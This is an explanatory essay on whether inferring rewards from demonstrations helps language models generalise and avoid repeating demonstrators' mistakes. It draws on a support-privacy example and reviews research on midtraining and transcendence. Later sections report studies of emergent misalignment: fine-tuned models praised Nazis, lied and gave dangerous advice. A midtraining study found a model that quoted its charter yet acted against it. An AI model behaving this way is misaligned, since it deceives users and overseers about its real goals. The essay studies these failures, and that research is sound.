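A developer does not need the demonstrator's true reward if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same best policy. Skalse and Abate prove that this condition holds for Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy demonstrators. All the rewards that fit rank all policies in the same order, provided that the demonstrators behave as the model assumes and that the developer uses the reward in the environment where it was learned.

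However, the proof assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy in every state, and it excludes states that never occur. If no doctor appears in the transcripts, they don't show how the agents would respond to a doctor's request. The guarantee therefore covers the prompts on which imitation already works, not the new ones where reward inference was supposed to do better.

Cao and colleagues connect the need to identify rewards with the Lucas critique in economics. People's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a model fitted to past decisions can mispredict how they will respond to a new policy. Knowing what people want would solve this, but only if it can be inferred from the data. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards that fit the same demonstrations can be as far apart in a new environment as the paper's distance measure allows. This can happen if the probabilities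 of what follows an action change at all, even in one state. That is a worst case, and a typical inferred reward may transfer better.

Within a single reply, the chosen token is always added to the end of the text, so the theorem about changed dynamics doesn't apply. It does apply to an agent whose actions have uncertain results. Suppose that the support agents release a file after a standard identity check, that 1% of the people who pass are impostors, and that the inferred average reward for releasing is 0.9. Rewards of 1 for a genuine customer and −9 for an impostor give this average, but so do rewards of 0.8 and 10.8. If the share of impostors later rises to 20%, the average reward for releasing falls to −1 under the first pair and rises to 2.8 under the second, which perversely favours impostors. The two pairs can't be told apart from the original behaviour, because the agents never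 knew whether they were releasing a file to a customer or an impostor.

Changing the discount factor can cause the same failure, and this can happen with text too. Suppose a two-step refusal is worth 1 in total and a two-step disclosure is worth 0. Potential shaping can add 20 to the disclosure's first step and subtract 20 from its second, which leaves its total unchanged without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the disclosure is worth $20 - 18 = 2$, more than the refusal. A developer can avoid this by using the same discount for inference and training, or by scoring only the finished reply. Neither fix solves the problem with the doctor's request.

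### Varied environments and varied prompts

Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations from two environments can be enough to narrow down a reward that one environment leaves ambiguous. The demonstrators' behaviour determines the reward up to a single constant if they have the same reward in both environments, and the environments differ sufficiently in how actions lead to new states or in how much demonstrators discount the future.

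Observing the same agents in a changed environment helps separate the reward for an action from the value of what follows. Suppose that opening a customer's file in the company's old software automatically emails a copy to whoever asked, and that agents rarely open files. They might dislike opening files or dislike sending them to strangers. Observing them with new software that doesn't send the email would help distinguish these explanations. If they now open files freely, they were avoiding the email.

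Transcripts seldom contain such an experiment. A new prompt changes the starting state but not the dynamics, and it adds its own unknown rewards and its own unknown constant. With two possible replies to each of 1,000 prompts, there are 2,000 rewards to find. The demonstrations give the difference between the two rewards for each prompt, which leaves 1,000 constants undetermined. Doubling the number of prompts doubles all of these numbers. Cao and colleagues also prove that if a process never returns to its starting state, its reward can't be identified even up to one overall constant, because changing all the rewards in that state by the same amount never affects a decision. This applies to a language model's reply, which only grows longer and so never returns to an earlier state.

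For ordinary text, the constants matter little, since they don't affect the choice between two replies to the same prompt. The more serious limitation is that the formula doesn't link one prompt to another. From a thousand refusals to strangers, a learner can infer nothing about how to answer a doctor unless it assumes that the same considerations apply to both.

Agents offer more scope for varying the environment. A company could record the same staff using different tools, or working under different rules about what happens after a disclosure. Cao and colleagues warn that the two environments must differ enough for the equations to be numerically stable, because the learner only has estimates of the demonstrators' probabilities. Recordings from two nearly identical versions of the software might identify the reward in theory but produce very inaccurate estimates of it in practice.

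### Assumptions that link prompts

Restricting the reward can help identify it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a closed-form description of all the compatible rewards and chooses among them using priors that favor sparse rewards, which have few non-zero entries, and low-rank rewards, which combine a few underlying patterns. Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. Cao and colleagues prove that, with deterministic dynamics, such a reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when a chain of shared predecessors connects all the states. Replies to different prompts have no predecessor in common, so text fails this condition if each finished reply is a separate state.

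Shenfeld and colleagues argue that all successful reward inference relies on "strong structural assumptions". They list the maximum-entropy model, the assumption that a classifier can distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and access to preference pairs. These assumptions make it possible to fit a reward, but none determines how the reward should treat an unfamiliar kind of request.

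For that, the assumption has to be about what the reward depends on. Suppose the only thing that matters is whether a reply gives data to someone who hasn't passed an identity check, and let $w$ be the reward for giving it. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on a single prompt then give $w = -1.386$, and the same value applies to every other prompt. For example, the model would refuse an unchecked caller who claims to be a doctor 80% of the time.

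But a reward based on another feature may fit the transcripts equally well. Suppose everyone in the transcripts who failed the check also gave no reason for asking. Then a reward that penalizes giving data to people who give no reason fits with the same weight. The doctor does give a reason, so refusing and disclosing score the same under this reward, and the assistant refuses half the time. If the learner splits the weight evenly between the two features, the assistant refuses two times in three. All three rewards fit the transcripts perfectly.

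The restriction would help an imitator just as much. With one feature and one weight, the maximum-entropy formula is a policy with one adjustable parameter, and fitting it to the transcripts by maximum likelihood gives the same weight and the same behaviour towards the doctor as reward inference. Reward inference has an advantage only if the restriction is easier to impose on a reward than on a policy. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this is so for tasks where judging an output is simpler than producing one.

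Joshi and colleagues' learner doesn't need to identify which candidate reward is correct, because it does well under all of them at once. This approach gives less guidance when the candidates conflict, for example if one requires the assistant to help a doctor in an emergency and another forbids it.

### Stating the purpose in words

If demonstrations don't make their purpose clear, a developer could explain it to the model. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses in training its Claude models. The document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. For the support assistant, a stated reason such as "customers decide who sees their records" would favour the identity check over the caller's excuse, whereas the transcripts alone don't favour either.

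One way to supply such statements is alignment midtraining, which trains a pre-trained model on documents about the intended rules or motives before fine-tuning it on demonstrations. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) tested the method on a problem much like that of the two features. Models assigned trading crews to voyages in an invented world, and their motive could be either to follow a charter or to hire the cheapest crew. The charter requires crews to be qualified and gives priority to those with the fewest voyages that year. It never mentions cost, so the researchers could set prices that made the two motives lead to the same choice or to different ones.

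They first trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When they tested it on assignments in which the two differed, it followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The same ambiguous demonstrations led to opposite behaviour, depending on the purpose the documents described.

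The effect was easy to undo. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) with examples in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The charter-trained model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, 164 charter-following examples reduced the other model's preference for profit from 92% to 46%.

This is less surprising if one counts only the informative examples. The other 8,028 fit both motives, so they provide no evidence for either. Every example that could distinguish the motives contradicted the documents, so even an ideal learner might have changed its conclusion unless it was very confident in the documents. That makes the result more worrying for real transcripts. If the agents' refusals fit both "protect the data" and "avoid an argument", and the agents disclosed data mainly when a caller became insistent, then only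 the few disclosures distinguish the two goals, and they favour the wrong one, "avoid an argument".

Baines and colleagues also tried a balanced mixture, with 80% ambiguous examples, 10% that favoured the charter and 10% that favoured profit. Both midtrained motives still weakened. A learner trying to decide which single motive was right might have kept the stated one, since the evidence was even. A model that imitated the mixture would make each choice some of the time.

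Another experiment tested whether stated rules extend to situations that the demonstrations omit. The fine-tuning demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven clauses, this time with examples that clearly followed the charter. The models learned those five whether or not they had first been midtrained on documents about it. On the two omitted clauses, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate from 19% to 53%, and that of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 26% to 37%. A support assistant that applied an undemonstrated privacy rule only half the time would still be a poor safeguard. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of the two clauses in the midtraining documents with general descriptions, so some of the apparent benefit of stating the rules came from additional demonstrations.

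Reward inference usually ends with reinforcement learning, so the researchers' next experiment bears on it more directly. They used a different model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and replaced supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments with reinforcement learning. Without a written reasoning step, midtraining raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points over a control model, compared with 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, and the midtrained and control models both mostly chose profit. With reasoning, midtraining had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterward. The model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. The reward came from known correct assignments rather than an inferred scoring function, but it had the same defect of giving equal credit to either motive.

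The version that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time discussed and endorsed it at similar rates in ordinary chat, so questioning the models would not have revealed the problem. A developer who gives a model a purpose in words therefore needs to test the model on cases where that purpose and competing purposes lead to different actions.

Other evidence on midtraining is mixed. Baines and colleagues cite two studies, one by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic and one by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI. In the first, documents about a constitution improved behaviour on unfamiliar agent tasks, and the effects could persist through reinforcement learning. The second found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during training for reasoning. Baines and colleagues' own results come mostly from single training runs in one simple invented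 world, and AI companies may have better methods. The charter they used is mainly a procedure for choosing crews, whereas Anthropic's constitution gives reasons. Reasons might extend further than a procedure because they can apply to cases that no clause mentions, but the charter experiments don't test this.

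## Leaving out the demonstrator's mistakes and doing better than it

Even if a developer knew exactly what the support agents wanted, some transcripts would still show them failing to achieve it. Advocates of reward inference expect it to leave out those failures, so that the assistant does better than the agents it learned from. Whether this works depends on the kind of mistake. A tired agent might occasionally give away a customer's address, which is a random error. But if an agent does so whenever a caller claims to be the customer's spouse, the error is systematic, and colleagues with the same training probably make it too.

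### Treating rare choices as slips

The Boltzmann-rational model, the usual way to allow for random errors, gives action $a$ in state $s$ the probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^*(s,a')/\lambda\big)},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward that follows if the demonstrator takes $a$ and then acts perfectly. The number $\lambda$ sets how error-prone the demonstrator is. A rare choice doesn't need a purpose of its own to explain it, because the model treats it as a slip.

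In the earlier example, the demonstrator refuses a prompt with probability 0.8 and complies with probability 0.2. The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models agree for a single choice, and with $\lambda = 1$ the inferred reward for refusing is $\ln 4$ higher than for complying. A perfect imitator complies one time in five, while a policy that maximizes only the inferred reward never complies.

Now add a KL penalty, with a uniform reference model that refuses and complies equally often. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy matches the demonstrator, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it refuses with probability

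$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.04} \approx 0.94.$$

The imitator can do this without any reward if its operator lowers the sampling temperature $\tau$. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the imitator's probabilities, so it also refuses 94% of the time. When there is a single choice and the reference is uniform, optimizing the inferred reward with KL weight $\beta$ always gives the same policy as sampling the imitator at temperature $\beta/\lambda$.

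Both methods amplify the more common choice, whether it is right or wrong. If the customer was asking for their own records and the agents refused because they worried about privacy, the error rate rises from 80% to 94%.

Further training of the same kind doesn't help. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses models that adapt to a single question by rewarding answers that match their own most common answer. If that answer starts with a probability of at least 75% and the model samples 32 answers per round, there is at least a 98% chance that it remains the most common answer through ten rounds, whether or not it is correct. Training on many questions at once can avoid this, because what a model learns from one question may correct its answer to another.

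Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a reward inferred with the Boltzmann model has the right optimal policies even though the model is wrong about the demonstrator. If the demonstrator takes every action with some probability, this happens exactly when the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state is also the best one. The errors can otherwise follow any pattern.

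This covers only the top choice. The inferred reward is sure to rank all policies correctly only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and differs from the assumed model in $\lambda$ at most. Suppose agents faced with a stranger offer an identity check 60% of the time, disclose 30% of the time and refuse outright 10% of the time. They disclose more often than they refuse only because disclosing ends the call sooner. The inferred reward correctly ranks the identity check first, but it gives disclosing $\ln 3$ more reward than refusing. When the identity-check system is down, an assistant that maximizes this reward will disclose.

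Other rationality models are less robust to error. Skalse and Abate prove that a model that assumes an optimal demonstrator isn't robust to any error. The maximum-entropy model, like the Boltzmann model, ranks all policies correctly only if its only error is in the weight on randomness.

### Whole replies

A reply consists of many choices, which makes lowering the temperature different from optimizing a reward. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature at each token is not the same as raising the probability of each whole response to a power. Temperature adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a token and then applies the power, while sharpening whole responses applies the power to each continuation before adding. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the two agree only when the rescaling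 factors applied at each token multiply to the same number for every possible response.

The difference can reverse the effect on safety. Suppose the demonstrator's refusals come in 20 equally likely wordings, each with probability 0.04, while every disclosure uses the same sentence, with probability 0.2. The first word determines whether the reply is a refusal. At a temperature of 0.5, the imitator refuses 94% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole replies instead gives each refusal a weight of 0.0016, or 0.032 in total, against 0.04 for the disclosure. The assistant then discloses 56% of the time, compared with 20% for the demonstrator.

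Reward inference also gives this bad result if it fits an unrestricted reward to whole replies, using a reference model that is uniform over the 21 replies, and then halves the KL weight. A more realistic reference model fixes the problem. If the reference model refuses and discloses equally often but uses the same wordings as the demonstrator, the inferred reward measures how far the demonstrator departs from that model. The variety of wordings then cancels out, and refusals return to 94%. A good reference model therefore gives reward inference an advantage over sharpening whole replies, though in this example the imitator achieves the same result by lowering its temperature.

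Karan and Du also show how much sharpening alone can achieve. Their sampler drafts a response, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the probability the model assigns to it. Without further training or a reward, this method nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and sometimes beat it on coding and science questions. Those tests measure accuracy, but sharpening can also confound comparisons of reward inference with imitation. If the imitator samples at a temperature of 1 and the other model has been optimized against a reward, sharpening may account for some or all of the difference.

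### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose that the agents refuse nearly all strangers but wrongly disclose the address 80% of the time when the caller claims to be the customer's spouse. Because disclosing is the more common action on these calls, the Boltzmann model treats the mistake as a preference and assigns disclosing a reward $\ln 4$ higher than refusing. Optimizing this reward with half the KL weight raises the disclosure rate on these calls from 80% to 94%.

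A reward that couldn't distinguish spouses from other strangers would avoid this. Say that supposed spouses make up 5% of calls, and that agents disclose on 2% of the rest. Disclosures are then 5.9% of the total, and a reward that doesn't separate the two groups treats all of these disclosures as slips. But it would also penalize agents for rightly making an exception, for example for a legal guardian, because the transcripts don't show whether agents are right to treat certain callers differently.

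Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure, biases included, that turns wants into actions. The person's behaviour is the policy $\pi = p(R)$, and an observer who sees only $\pi$ must infer both $R$ and $p$. Any reward fits, because there is always a planner that produces $\pi$ from it. The ambiguities in the previous section shrink when the learner sees an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments. This ambiguity may remain however much behaviour the learner sees, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly.

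The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. For the support agents they would be:

- The agents want nothing, and behave as they do regardless.
- The agents want to do exactly what they did in every situation, and succeed.
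- The agents want to avoid exactly what they did in every situation, and always make the worst possible choice.

Given any explanation that fits the behaviour, a brief program can recover $\pi$ by applying the explanation's planner to its reward, and another can turn $\pi$ into any of the three explanations above. Each of the three is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. By a similar argument, reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given adds almost nothing to the length. Agents who value privacy and protect it imperfectly behave just like agents who want data to leak and are equally bad at leaking it. An assistant that adopted the second goal and pursued it competently would do great harm.

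The explanation that the agents wanted to do exactly what they did is less alarming, but it defeats the purpose of inferring a reward, because a policy that maximizes the reward it implies copies the agents on every call, including the calls from supposed spouses.

The result depends on using a programming language in which the conversions are short, which is reasonable for ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest, but they only argue that sensible ones are much longer. Their reasons are that a sensible explanation has to specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that people disagree about what counts as rational. I find this argument convincing.

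Methods for language models fix one planner instead of searching over all of them. They usually choose the maximum-entropy model, which rules out agents who pursue the opposite of what they want. But any demonstrator bias missing from the chosen planner ends up in the inferred reward.

### When the model of people is wrong

Steinhardt and Evans describe how this happens when a learner is wrong about what people can do, what they know, or what they are planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew its opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their password, it may conclude that they like resetting it. Support transcripts can mislead a learner in similar ways. If an agent never passes calls to the fraud team because their software has no button for it, a learner unaware of this might infer that the agent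 dislikes doing so. An agent who can't see a warning on a customer's file may disclose an address that the warning was meant to protect.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulate a systematic bias. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, since waiting only reduces the reward. After she has relaxed for six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she does it, the learner attributes her behaviour mostly to noise and goes back to roughly its initial estimate. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

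A learner can predict behavior well and still make such errors. In another of their examples, someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. One that understands the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99%, and the wrong reward would then fit better. Companies are also more likely to have short records of many people than long records of a few, so the day that reveals the goal may be missing. Similarly, a support transcript generally ends before a disclosure causes harm.

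A slightly wrong rationality model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. In their later paper, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. Misjudging the demonstrator's discount factor or how actions lead to outcomes, by any amount, however small, can produce an error of at least 0.5.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any rationality model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can lead to a very large error. The proof relies on demonstrators who are almost indifferent, which they think is unlikely. For example, if the rate at which agents refuse falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, refusing goes from scoring 0.004 more than disclosing to scoring 0.004 less. A policy that maximizes the reward then switches from always refusing to always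 disclosing, however small the gap. Skalse and Abate are surely right that such weak preferences are unlikely for routine requests, but on unusual requests, where agents disagree with each other, the transcripts could well be close to an even split.

These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong rationality models caused large errors in the reward, but more accurate models reduced the errors. They also cite Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn the rationality model from data and ran into significant practical difficulties.

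### Judgements from outside the demonstrations

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their theorem makes the problem hopeless. People constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to produce these judgements, so people must also share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest giving a learner a minimal set of these "normative assumptions" and letting it infer the rest from data.

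Even a little such knowledge can help a lot. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can find a policy guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator if it knows which features of behaviour count in favour and which count against. The method needs hand-chosen features and a reward that adds them up. The support company could tell the learner that giving data to a caller who hasn't passed the identity check counts against a reply. The disclosures to supposed spouses would then count as mistakes, however common they were.

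The company could use this fact without inferring a reward, by deleting the offending transcripts and imitating the rest. Either way, most of the improvement would come from the assumption. Inferring a reward might still help more on calls unlike any in the transcripts, but that is the separate claim about generalization.

Another possible reply is that a language model's pre-training data already contains a lot of information about human error, including descriptions of tired workers, procrastinators, fraudsters who pose as relatives, and people who regret what they did. The model could therefore recognize a disclosure to a supposed spouse as a mistake even if the agents made it 80% of the time. This doesn't refute the theorem, because taking people's accounts of their own mistakes at face value is a normative assumption, but the assumption is sensible and pre-training supplies it with little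 extra effort.

It is hard to get training to use this knowledge. Reward inference treats every demonstration as better than the model's own reply, so enough transcripts of agents disclosing information to spouses will make the reward favour disclosure, even if the model already knew it was a mistake. A developer could ask the model to flag likely mistakes in the transcripts before training. But that would also help a model trained by imitation, so this too is an argument for using the model's judgement rather than for inferring a reward.

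### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

The best-known evidence that an inferred reward can lead to better performance than the demonstrator's comes from robotics and video games. Brown and colleagues observe that standard reward inference searches for a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal. Maximum-entropy methods allow for occasional mistakes, but their results still depend on how well the demonstrator performed.

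Their method, T-REX, starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward $r(s)$ for each state so that higher-ranked demonstrations get a higher total. The probability that demonstration $j$ ranks above demonstration $i$ is

$$P(j \succ i) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in j} r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in i} r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in j} r(s)},$$

the same formula that developers use to fit reward models to preference pairs. A reward of zero everywhere, which explains any unranked demonstrations, fails here because it predicts a tie. Reinforcement learning then optimizes the fitted reward.

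In the robot experiments, simulated robots had to run forward as fast as possible. Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward, saved copies of it as it improved, and recorded one run from each copy. They kept only the worst runs, as few as nine for some of the tests, and trained the reward model on 5,000 pairs of short clips from them. Across the robot tasks and a set of Atari games, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The method still worked when the rankings contained substantial errors. It could also roughly rank a learner's attempts by the order in which they were made, since later attempts tend to be better.

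The rankings made this possible. In the robot experiments they came from the true reward, so they gave the learner information about the goal that wasn't in the runs themselves. If faster runs always rank higher, a reward that increases with speed fits the rankings, and it keeps increasing at speeds above that of the fastest run. Without rankings, a learner would have no basis for scoring the fast runs above the slow ones.

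Extrapolation also requires the trend to continue. More speed is always better in the running task, but a customer support assistant can be too cautious. Suppose a supervisor ranks the support transcripts and puts replies with more identity checks above replies with fewer. A reward that increases with the number of checks fits this ranking perfectly, but an assistant optimized on it might ask customers for five proofs of identity before telling them their account balance.

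D-REX, a follow-up to T-REX, is designed to work without human rankings. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) first trains an imitator, then adds increasing amounts of random noise to its actions and ranks the noisier runs lower. The reward model learns from this ranking as in T-REX. The method assumes that performance steadily worsens as noise increases, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that this may not hold in more complex domains.

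Systematic errors break the assumption. The imitator that discloses to supposed spouses 80% of the time does so only 65% of the time when half of its decisions are replaced with coin flips. D-REX ranks this noisier version lower although it is safer, so the reward model learns that disclosing to spouses is good. When the errors are random, the ranking is right. A policy that refuses 80% of the time when it should always refuse gets worse with noise, and the reward correctly favors refusing more. But D-REX has then learned only that the imitator's most common choice is better than chance, and lowering the sampling temperature relies on the same assumption.

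### Imitators that outperform their demonstrators

Later work on chess shows that plain imitation can do better than the demonstrator, although Brown and colleagues say that neither it nor the standard methods can. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 50 million parameters to predict the next characters in records of human games. They drew on about a billion games from the website Lichess but excluded players above a certain rating, and they did not tell the models which moves were good. They measured the models' strength by having them play the chess program Stockfish.

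At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always makes the move it assigns the highest probability, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 each reached a rating of about 1500.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of this setting, whether an imitator can do better than its demonstrators depends on temperature. If each demonstrator is equally likely to have produced any given example, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 plays like a random member of the group, and can't do better on average than the group's best member. Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote. If one player blunders in the opening and another in the endgame, the vote can avoid both blunders. Lowering the temperature also works with a single demonstrator who usually makes the best move but sometimes makes a random one, which reward inference would treat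 as a slip.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This is encouraging for safety, where rare decisions can also cause most of the harm.

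The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' games were too similar, and found that their moves varied less in common positions. Stronger players may make fewer random mistakes and share more of the mistakes that remain, leaving fewer that a vote can correct.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They created simulated experts with incomplete knowledge of a fictional world, had them write short texts, and fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on those texts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When its answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a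 single expert.

This works because the mistakes are scattered. About 20 experts give the right answer, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right answer gets the most votes. A decision between refusing and disclosing has only one wrong answer. If 80 of 100 agents choose it, it wins the vote 80 to 20, and lowering the temperature makes it even more likely. Many safety decisions have this form, so the figure for invented facts may not apply to them.

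Abreu and colleagues also found that imitation can overcome errors that most experts share. If experts write more about the subjects they know, the right answer can be the most common one in the training data even when most experts would get it wrong. With enough experts who stayed close to their own subjects, the model was almost perfectly accurate, although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Suppose one support agent in five can recognize the spouse pretext, and the company sends these agents 60% of the calls that use it. Refusal is then the most common reply in the transcripts, and an imitator at low temperature will usually refuse. Reward inference under the Boltzmann model benefits too, since it also depends only on which reply is most common.

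Majority voting can't turn slow runs into a fast one, as T-REX did, because sampling at a low temperature only selects among choices that the demonstrators already made. Zhang and colleagues removed errors without inferring a reward, but they stress that this isn't evidence of new abstract reasoning. Abreu and colleagues, also without inferring a reward, got somewhat further on questions that required combining facts known to different experts. Their model answered 34% of these correctly, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule.

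### Demonstration quality in language models

Evidence from ordinary language tasks is more limited. Zhang and colleagues tested existing language models with up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. This is consistent with lower temperatures removing random errors, but the researchers did not control the quality of the models' training text.

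*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) did vary the demonstrator, comparing models trained to carry out command-line tasks by imitating different teacher models. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the best student even though its demonstrations were the hardest to imitate, while teachers that were easier to imitate, including Claude Opus 4.6, produced weaker students. So a close match to the demonstrations is a poor sign of how well a student will perform. However, the teachers differed in many ways besides their mistakes, and the comparison didn't involve an inferred reward.

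A direct test would plant disclosures in two sets of support transcripts, at random in one set and only to callers who claim to be the customer's spouse in the other, with the same number in each. Researchers would train one model by reward inference and one by plain imitation on each set. They would sample the imitator at several temperatures so that sharpening alone couldn't explain a difference. The theory predicts little difference between the methods when the errors are random. If the reward-trained model disclosed less to supposed spouses than the imitator did at any temperature when the errors were systematic, that would show that inferring a reward can separate a mistake from a preference, at least with the help of what the model learned in pre-training.

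## What plain imitation already provides

When a pre-trained language model imitates a narrow set of demonstrations, its behaviour on unrelated subjects can also change, in ways that depend on what the demonstrations suggest about their author. People who argue for inferring a reward often assume instead that an imitator learns only what the demonstrators wrote and nothing about why they wrote it, which would be a fair description of a small network trained from scratch.

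### Insecure code and its excuses

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws and the replies didn't mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

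Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the models misbehave broadly. The insecure code was the same whether or not users gave a legitimate purpose, so a model that had learned only to write such code should have behaved the same way in both cases.

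The excuse protected the models only partly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom data seven times and asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. With plain wording, almost none of the answers were misaligned. When the question began "I'm preparing materials for my class", as a training request might, 7.1% were. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, and GPT-4o trained on the classroom data reached only 0.3%.

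Real transcripts contain mostly good examples, so Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told the model to fill in a Python template. GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% with the same kind of prompt. Some misalignment of this kind remained even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. The support company's transcripts also contain 5% wrongful disclosures, so an assistant could pass a general safety test and still misbehave in conversations that resemble those calls.

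But human mistakes may be less harmful to imitate than deliberately flawed text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, reports that fine-tuning on wrong advice generated by a language model, in subjects from law to car maintenance, produced broad misalignment. Natural human-written data did so only when the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A tired agent's lapse is therefore unlikely to make the assistant broadly misaligned.

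### What sort of character would write this?

The most developed explanation comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic, in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each demonstration is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. In probabilities, for a character $c$,

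$$p(c \mid x, y) \propto p(c)\, p(y \mid x, c).$$

Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 that the Assistant is conscientious rather than malicious. A conscientious programmer leaves an unmentioned security flaw in 1% of replies, and a malicious one in 50%. Each flawed reply multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so two of them bring the odds to about 25 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would probably supply it, so the odds would barely move. Training by gradient descent isn't exact Bayesian updating, but the calculation gives the right pattern for the insecure code and the classroom version.

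Wang and colleagues found something like such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and looked for the features that became more active after training on bad advice. Of the 2.1 million features, the one that controlled misalignment most strongly corresponded to a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

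In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the training prompts in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such trend. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice also cut misalignment by about half, which the persona account doesn't obviously predict.

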